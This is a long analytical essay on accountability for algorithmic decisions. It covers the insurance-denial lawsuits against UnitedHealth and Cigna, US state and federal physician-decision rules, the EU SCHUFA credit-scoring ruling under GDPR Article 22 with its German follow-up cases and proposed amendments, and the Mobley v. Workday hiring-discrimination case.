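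UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a procedure in which doctors make every denial. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, the coordinator refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The director then reviews the patient's clinical information individually. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan ahead. The company has called the lawsuit's claims "unfounded allegations", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

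According to the 2025 court order, the company denied any use of nH Predict, but the 2026 memorandum has a section on how care coordinators use it. The two statements are consistent if the earlier one referred only to coverage decisions.

Even if a doctor signs every denial, as UnitedHealth says, the software could still influence who is denied, as the plaintiffs claim. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient will need 17 days of care, and her coordinator's performance rating depends on staying close to that number. On day 16, the coordinator can approve another week or refer the case to a doctor as doubtful. If the coordinator refers it because of the target, the prediction has helped determine which patients risk a denial, though the doctor who signs may never have seen it.

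UnitedHealth's denial rate offers some circumstantial evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which settled what documents the company must hand over, cites an October 2024 Senate investigation. The investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth began using the company and its software together, so the increase could be due as much to new staff, criteria or targets as to the software's predictions. Post-hospital care also includes inpatient rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, and the court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

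### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs' most quoted claim is that more than 90% of UnitedHealth's payment denials, and more than 80% of its prior authorisation denials, are reversed on appeal. They present this as proof that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate. Critics of Cigna have used a similar number. In a letter that ProPublica reported, the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorisation denials, though she said only that it might be "illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans.

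Even if these figures are right, they describe only the denials that patients challenged. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and v the share of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the correct result, the share of all denials that were wrong lies somewhere between

a·v and 1 − a·(1 − v)

Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% appealed and 90% of them won, the error rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99.5%, if every one was wrong. Federal data for 2021 suggest that appeals are even rarer, at about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials, according to Rogin's reporting for PBS. With the same 90% success rate, that would widen the range to between 0.18% and 99.98%.

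The true figure may well be lower than the reversal rate, because people with a strong case and a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal. Patients may also win by sending records the first reviewer never had. On the other hand, very sick people may be the least able to fight a wrong denial. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays any claim that reaches the late stages of appeal, to keep it out of court, and that it issues a new denial soon after a patient wins. If so, some reversals reflect the company's legal tactics and are weak evidence of whether the original denial was right.

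Checking a random sample of denials avoids this problem. The inspector general of the US health department did this for large Medicare Advantage insurers in a 2022 report and found that 13% of the denied requests for advance authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but still about one denial in eight. The sample came from June 2019, a month before naviHealth began work for UnitedHealth, so it does not measure nH Predict's effect there.

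Appeals are also a poor remedy for the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Dopke signed Cigna's refusal to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor made a bad decision even though he had looked at the records rather than just signing the denial.

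### What remains of the lawsuits

Neither insurer has lost at trial. The judges' main rulings came on motions to dismiss, where a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The court allowed three of the six plaintiffs to continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members under the federal law on employee benefits. Two of those three could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

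The other three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue either of the surviving legal claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that Cigna had not used PxDx to review their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients often can't tell from a denial whether software was involved, and these three had apparently assumed incorrectly that it was.

The surviving claims depend on what it means for a doctor to decide. Cigna's plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so when they used PxDx. The judge held that a plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached a similar conclusion about a California law under which only a licensed physician or other competent professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that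 if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs proposed to ask on 29 October for permission to represent other customers. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

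In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the judge dismissed five of seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions, and Congress has barred states from regulating the same subject in these plans. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because the court can decide them just by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with the company's own documents. Those documents told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions and did not mention AI.

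This is a narrow basis for a remedy, because an insurer could weaken such claims by disclosing its software in the brochure, without giving doctors any more time. The California law offers stronger protection because an insurer cannot contract out of it.

Still, the contract claims have given the plaintiffs access to useful evidence. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether its developers had designed nH Predict to replace doctors, how the company evaluated and disciplined care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board had said about the tool. She refused to order the company to produce the tool's source code, data and rules. The case may therefore show whether staff had to follow the tool's predictions, but it is less likely to show how accurate those predictions were.

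Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek permission to represent other customers and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip. In its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates. The plaintiffs, who want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, had opposed the amendment. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they complained that UnitedHealth was late in raising the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

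Neither suit names a signing doctor as a defendant. ProPublica published the names of several Cigna doctors, but the patients sued the companies that designed the process, which makes the doctors less likely to become moral crumple zones.

### Laws that require a doctor's decision

California strengthened its law with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It prohibits an insurer's "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. That wording would cover a rule-based matcher, so showing that PxDx is not an algorithm would do little to help Cigna under the law. Arizona, Texas and Maryland passed related laws in 2025.

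Since 2024, Medicare Advantage rules have required insurers to consider each patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, told insurers in February 2024 that software may help predict how long a patient will stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending care. The insurer has to reassess the patient first. This guidance directly addresses the kind of practice alleged in *Lokken*.

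| Rule | Who decides | What the decision must take into account | Minimum review time or limits on staff targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's older law | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Not specified in the provision at issue in the Cigna case | None |
| California's SB 1120 | The same | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | None |
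| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other qualified professional must review medical denials | Medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes | None |
| Arizona's 2025 law | A medical director, using independent judgement | More than someone else's recommendation | None |
| Texas's 2025 law | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part | Not specified | None |

California's older law and the Texas law mainly regulate who, or what, makes the decision. SB 1120 and the Medicare Advantage rules also specify what the reviewer must consider. This indirectly regulates the time spent on a review, because nobody can weigh a patient's clinical history in 1.2 seconds. But someone has to prove how long the review took, and an ordinary patient has only a letter with a doctor's name on it, not the leaked spreadsheet that ProPublica had.

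None of the rules in the table limits staff targets, which are central to the allegations about nH Predict. A doctor could read the whole file, as SB 1120 requires, while a target determined which files reached her. In late 2024, CMS proposed further safeguards on AI in Medicare Advantage, but it left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

The state laws also have limited reach. Under the reasoning in *Lokken*, SB 1120 probably can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans. When employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, federal law exempts them from most state insurance rules. Many of the people most likely to need weeks of nursing care therefore depend on the federal rules alone.

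There is little public evidence of enforcement. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time, and Maryland makes insurers report whether they used AI or other software in their denials. These powers could expose a system like PxDx without a leak, but their existence is not evidence that anyone has used them. Among the tests of physician-decision laws described here, the Cigna case is the furthest along. It relies on California's older provision and is more than a year from trial.

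In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. It brings AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for relatively few services. Technology companies review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may recommend against payment, using Medicare's existing coverage criteria.

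The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent care judged to be wasteful. CMS says it will adjust their payments for quality and audit their work. Even so, the pilot requires a clinician's decision but gives the clinician's employer a financial reason to prefer a refusal, and it sets no minimum review time. Savings will be a poor measure of the pilot's success, because a wrong refusal saves Medicare as much as a right one. To tell them apart, CMS would need to have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

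## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as the decision

At each of Cigna and UnitedHealth, the same corporate group ran the software and employed the doctors who signed the denials. In German consumer lending, a credit agency called SCHUFA calculates a score, and a separate firm, the bank, buys the score and decides whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that the score can itself be the decision, even though SCHUFA does not lend money.

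SCHUFA holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit enquiries a day, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Banks, landlords, phone companies and utilities use its scores. To calculate a score, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to pay.

### What Article 22 prohibits

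Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In all three cases, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

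Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employee who approves every output might seem to take a decision outside its scope. Green found this weakness in similar policies. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent it in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, a person who routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

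The caseworker who has four minutes per file would probably fail that last requirement. But the guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate, and they do not bind courts. They also concern people inside the organisation that makes the decision, so they are of little help when one firm produces a score with no human involved and another firm acts on it, however many reviewers the second firm employs.

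### A loan refused in 2018

In July 2018, a woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. According to PPC Land, she had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. If the score is read as a chance of repayment, the risk that she would not pay was about one in seven.

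She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached the score, and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, and that the customers made the decisions about contracts.

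The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. The woman, whom the courts call OQ, challenged that refusal before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court how to interpret Article 22. The case is therefore formally against the state of Hesse, with SCHUFA as an intervener, and the bank was not a party.

### How the Court reasoned

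In the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court noted that under the preamble a decision "may include a measure", and that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. It concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

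The Court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, and the German court's question already described the calculation as automated. The Court looked for automation in SCHUFA's work, where there was no human reviewer, and did not ask whether someone at the bank had looked at the application.

The Court considered the bank's conduct under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that, on those facts, the score plays a "determining role" in whether credit is granted and significantly affects the person, so calculating it is a decision under Article 22.

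Human review at the bank affects whether the score counts as the decision only by changing how much the score matters. If the bank's staff often lend to people with low scores because of other information in the file, the score no longer has a determining role. If they almost never do, reading the application doesn't change SCHUFA's position. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a particular loan officer's review was genuine.

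The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would create a "lacuna in legal protection". If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not demand an explanation of its logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could perhaps demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not have the information.

The Court closed this legal form of the accountability gap by assigning the duties of a decision-maker to the producer of the evidence. It reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, so SCHUFA may not calculate such scores automatically unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on scoring was enough, because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation.

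The ruling does not cover every producer. SCHUFA is a *controller*, an organisation that decides why and how it processes personal data, and it sends a finished score to another controller. A developer that only supplies software for the city benefits office to run on its own files would usually have a different legal status, so the man with the back injury would have to seek a remedy from the city. The EU's AI Act places duties directly on developers and deployers, while American plaintiffs have tried to hold software vendors liable under discrimination law.

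### A duty that depends on someone else's conduct

SCHUFA's defence has some force, because SCHUFA does not choose the bank's cut-off and cannot make the bank ignore a good salary. Under the Court's test, the same score, calculated in the same way for the same person, could be a prohibited decision if SCHUFA sends it to a bank that rejects every low scorer, but mere information if the bank treats it as one item among many.

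SCHUFA also needs to know whether it may calculate a score before it does so, but the bank uses the score only afterwards. And a score may decide one application without deciding another. If a bank refuses everyone below a certain score and then examines the income of everyone above it, the score decides the applications of those below the cutoff, but not that of a high scorer whom the bank rejects for lack of income.

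A scorer could learn more about what customers do with its scores by making them state in their contracts how they will use the scores, and by auditing them. SCHUFA had even less excuse for not knowing in the case of OQ's loan, because it had supplied a scorecard made specifically for TeamBank. It also builds its scores from records of past loans, so it could compare the enquiries it receives with the loans people later take out. That comparison would be imperfect, because an applicant who found a cheaper loan elsewhere would look like someone the bank had refused.

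Even a bank's own refusal rate can be misleading. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or it may be refusing people whose low incomes would have ruled them out anyway. As in the Dane County bail trial, decisions can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it. One way to test for influence is to compare applicants just below the bank's cut-off with applicants just above it, who should be much alike in other respects. Here are two invented banks, each with 200 applicants on either side of the cut-off.

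| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Refused just below the cut-off | 190 | 190 |
| Refused just above the cut-off | 40 | 176 |
| Extra refusals below the cut-off | 150 | 14 |

Both banks refuse 95% of the applicants just below the line. At the first bank, about 150 of the 190 people it refused would probably have got a loan with a slightly higher score. At the second, only about 14 would have, so it evidently refused most of them for other reasons. The first bank draws strongly on the score in any ordinary sense, and the second hardly does.

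This method would not work for a bank that gives the score gradually increasing weight instead of using a cut-off. Such a bank could rerun a sample of old applications without the score and count how many outcomes changed. It could also count the low scorers its staff had lent to and check what in their files had persuaded the staff. All of these tests need the bank's records, which a refused applicant does not have.

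### German courts disagree about proof

The Court of Justice had relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about banks, so other German courts had to decide what to assume about banks when a new claimant sued SCHUFA. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal review written two years after the ruling, found that these courts disagreed.

| Court | Date | Approach | Result |
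|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score is decisive is enough | Barred SCHUFA from calculating and passing on the score by purely automated means |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | The claimant must show that the score determined a specific decision | Rejected the claim |
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Inferred a determining role from the score's commercial use and letters from banks | Barred automated scoring of the claimant and awarded 1,000 euros |
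| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | Presumed a determining role unless SCHUFA could disprove it | Awarded 3,000 euros for several violations |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | The claimant must show that the score determined a specific decision | Rejected the claim |

SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings against it. The two higher courts found that the claimants had not given enough detail to show that the score had determined the outcome in their cases, not that banks ignore the score. They also saw no general presumption in the EU judgment that would have spared the claimants from showing this.

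The higher courts also pointed to German lending law, which requires banks to consider factors such as income and assets. But as with Cigna's doctors, a duty to assess each case does not show that anyone did. PayTechLaw adds that the duty is less clear for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases, where a lender is also most likely to automate everything.

Requiring specific proof from claimants partly reopens the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close. A person asks for an explanation because she does not know what happened to her application. If she must first prove that the score decided it, she needs evidence from inside the bank before she can get information from SCHUFA. The requirement also gives a scorer a reason to avoid learning how its customers use its scores.

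The Bayreuth court's presumption seems a better fit. The claimant had shown actual refusals, some of which mentioned the score, and the judges thought it highly unusual for a mass-market lender to accept someone after a negative SCHUFA result. SCHUFA could have answered with figures from its customers. The case for requiring specific proof is stronger when someone seeks damages than when they only want to know how SCHUFA arrived at a number, since a person whom the bank would have refused anyway has lost less because of the score.

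PayTechLaw reports that claimants have so far sued only SCHUFA, although a bank that automatically refuses applicants with low scores risks breaching Article 22 itself. It advises banks that want to avoid giving the score a "determining role" to assess each applicant as a whole and document it, possibly including the involvement of a person. Such records would be useful if they showed what the loan officer looked at and how often she lent despite a low score. A standard sentence in every file saying that she had considered all the circumstances would, like the Cigna doctors' signatures, be little evidence that she had.

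### What SCHUFA has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what explanation people are owed about automated decisions, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after the agency's automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough.

The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result, in a form the customer can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

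The Wiesbaden court applied both EU rulings to OQ's case on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land, the bank, TeamBank, said that it requested the score for every application but also considered income, debts and its own measures. The court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient even if other factors had affected the outcome. TeamBank had obtained a special scorecard for this loan because the loan attracted riskier borrowers than ordinary banking, and the court reasoned that a score tailored in this way must carry substantial weight.

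That reasoning is easier on applicants than the approach in Munich and Nuremberg, because it infers strong reliance from how the two firms set up the score. The inference is plausible because a bank has little reason to order a scorecard it does not intend to use. But a bank could order a tailored score to improve a small part of its assessment, so the inference is less reliable than a count of how many low scorers got loans.

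SCHUFA now has to tell OQ which kinds of data it used, why they help predict repayment and whether her neighbourhood affected her score. It must list the factors from most to least influential and explain how changes in her data would have altered the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret.

An explanation like this might let her find a mistake. Statistical scores are bound to misjudge some people, because a reliable person in a group with many defaulters gets a low score. But the ruling came seven years and four months after the bank's refusal. The court told the Hessian commissioner to enforce her right to an explanation and let him choose how, but it did not order anyone to reconsider the loan. It also allowed appeals, including one directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court.

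In April 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score with twelve published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, so that people could add up their own points. The Wiesbaden judges saw this as a reason to doubt SCHUFA's need for secrecy. The change should make errors much easier to spot, but it doesn't reduce the weight a bank gives the score. A score that everyone understands could still determine the outcome of just as many applications.

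### The attempt to amend Article 22

On the day of the Wiesbaden decision, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a new version of Article 22. Its explanatory recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have clarified that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". It would also have made the contract exception easier to use, by letting a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

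European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of campaign groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Court of Justice had relied on that prohibition when it interpreted "decision" broadly in OQ's case. If the article became a permission with conditions, it would still allow only the three cases that had been exceptions, but a future court would have less reason to extend it to a firm that only supplies a score.

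In February 2026, the first compromise text from the Council, where the member states negotiate their common position, left out the Article 22 change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the omission. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained that the country chairing the talks had reinstated the change in a different form. This version keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, the prohibition and the three exceptions. It also keeps the Commission's more permissive reading of the contract exception, which now appears in the recital.

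What remains of the proposal matters mostly to lenders. A bank that could employ loan officers but prefers software would have a firmer legal basis for automating its refusals. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then make automation "necessary" by designing its business around it. A refused applicant would still have the right to ask for a human, but only after the refusal. This would protect only people who knew to ask, and in American health insurance very few did.

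It is less clear whether the change would help SCHUFA. OQ wanted a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA, but the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be read to include the scorer's customer. By late 2025 the German government was preparing a more direct solution, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which would authorise credit scoring under the exception for national law. Such a law would have to include safeguards and could not simply declare that a scorer's interests outweigh those of the people it scores.

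The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and that the two will then negotiate. EU leaders now aim to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027, according to a law firm's summary (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Until a new text takes effect, the existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of it apply.

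### The British alternative

Britain kept Article 22 in its own law when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

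The Act therefore writes into law a requirement that the EU has left to guidelines. It is also more permissive about decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It removes the general prohibition on them and keeps strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

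A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a loan officer made a decision, because it can now admit that software made it without having to fit one of three exceptions. That could make the bank's records more accurate, but more people will receive decisions in which no human took part and will have to request a review themselves.

The British definition also depends on whether a human is involved in taking the decision, which most naturally means the bank's decision. A British court may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but does not have to follow it. If the court treated a credit score as mere preparation, the bank would have to explain its decision to the applicant, but the agency would hold the information needed to explain the score. Unless the bank obtained that information by contract, a refused applicant in Britain could be unable to get an explanation of the score, as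 OQ was in 2018.

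## Mobley v. Workday: whether a software vendor answers for hiring decisions

In Europe, SCHUFA became answerable for a score that a bank acted on. In the United States, a rejected job applicant is suing Workday, which sells recruitment software, for discrimination, even though other companies were doing the hiring. His lawsuit relies on civil rights laws that Congress wrote long before employers used such software.

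### A hundred applications

Derek Mobley is Black, over forty, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. After he lost an IT job around 2017, he applied for more than a hundred positions at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

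*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the ruling in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of Mobley's case proceed, sets out his allegations. He would find a job on a site such as LinkedIn, follow the link to a Workday page on the employer's website and upload a résumé showing that he had graduated in 1995. Many employers also made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, on which he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse. He alleges that Workday's software learned from biased data and used this material to recommend accepting or rejecting him. He once applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

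Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) uses Workday's court filings to describe the three features now in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might consider again. Workday says two different companies built them and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

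### Workday's defence

Workday says it supplies software and its customers choose whom to hire. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its tools consider only job qualifications. In a November 2026 filing, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge.

An employer that can ignore a score keeps decision authority, but recruiters who open only the highest-scoring applications never exercise it over the other applicants. Even recruiters who read every résumé may follow a biased tool. In an experiment cited in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people screening résumés. Workday also weakened its defence when it promised on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning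 or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean recording an application's outcome, which is often a rejection.

The court dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that one problem was his failure to say whether the software applied the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or some combination. The distinction matters because a tool that only carries out an employer's instructions leaves the choice with the employer. Mobley then amended his complaint.

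### An agent but not an agency

The federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and they define an employer to include "any agent of" one. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces these laws, argued that Mobley's amended complaint alleged enough to treat Workday as an employment agency, an agent or an indirect employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory, accepted the agent theory and did not need to decide the indirect employer theory.

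An employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, which is different from screening people who have already applied. Mobley had found the openings himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply, and he offered no facts suggesting that Workday recruited anyone. Fetch, which looks for past applicants to suggest, seems closer to an agency's work, but the ruling did not discuss it.

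An outside firm can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such jobs, and Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated them to Workday. She saw no legal difference between delegating them to software and to a person. In an older case, an appeals court held a retirement-plan administrator liable for using tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

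This does not make every software company an agent. Suppose an employer sorts its applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in determining whom to hire. Nor is the company that provides the email service for sending rejections. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

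The distinction is easy to apply to a spreadsheet but harder to apply to a tool like Candidate Skills Match. If an employer lists ten skills and the software counts how many appear on a résumé, the tool is close to a spreadsheet. If the software judges that "client support" is equivalent to "customer service", it is interpreting evidence. If it also lowers applicants' scores for a gap in employment, the vendor has added a criterion that the employer may not know about. Adding a criterion looks most like taking part in the decision, if the employer uses the result. Lin did not have to define the boundary because she was only ruling on a motion to dismiss.

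Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor knowingly selling a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor counted as an agent, it appeared nobody would be liable. Lin said the agent theory was meant to fill this accountability gap.

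Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. His claims of *disparate impact* survived. An employment practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, such as people over forty, significantly more than others, even if nobody intends it.

Lin thought that a hundred rejections across many industries helped to make such a claim plausible. They would be much weaker as proof. If employers advanced one in twenty qualified applicants at random, someone who applied for a hundred jobs would get nowhere with a probability of

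0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Even without any bias, if employers advanced one in twenty applicants, about 59 of every 10,000 people who each applied for a hundred jobs would be rejected for all of them. If employers advanced only one in fifty, about 1,300 would be. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare the success rates of different groups.

### The fight over suing together

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty, who could then join a collective claim of age discrimination. Four other plaintiffs over forty were already in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes what Mobley had to clear at this preliminary stage as a "low bar". The alleged use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was enough of a common policy to meet it.

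Workday objected that employers can choose whether to use its AI features. The court answered that the collective included only people whose prospective employer had used those features, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) reports that Lin also held that the plaintiffs could try to prove the system's effect on older applicants for the whole group, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave the system. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU court made the weight that lenders give to a score central to whether the law applies.

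In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied for work elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters. ITPro reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses information such as employment gaps as a stand-in for protected traits, which may count against people who have been ill. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

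That September, the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The collective now faces a tougher standard, because courts take "a more exacting look" at whether the members' situations are similar once the parties have exchanged evidence, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. As of late November 2026, no court had found Workday liable or ruled that its tools discriminate.

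Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. If that is right, the objection is serious, because applicants can't blame a rejection on a feature the employer had switched off. But applicants usually can't see an employer's settings, so they had little chance of checking before they joined the lawsuit. Several patients who sued Cigna had the same trouble finding out whether software had reviewed their claims.

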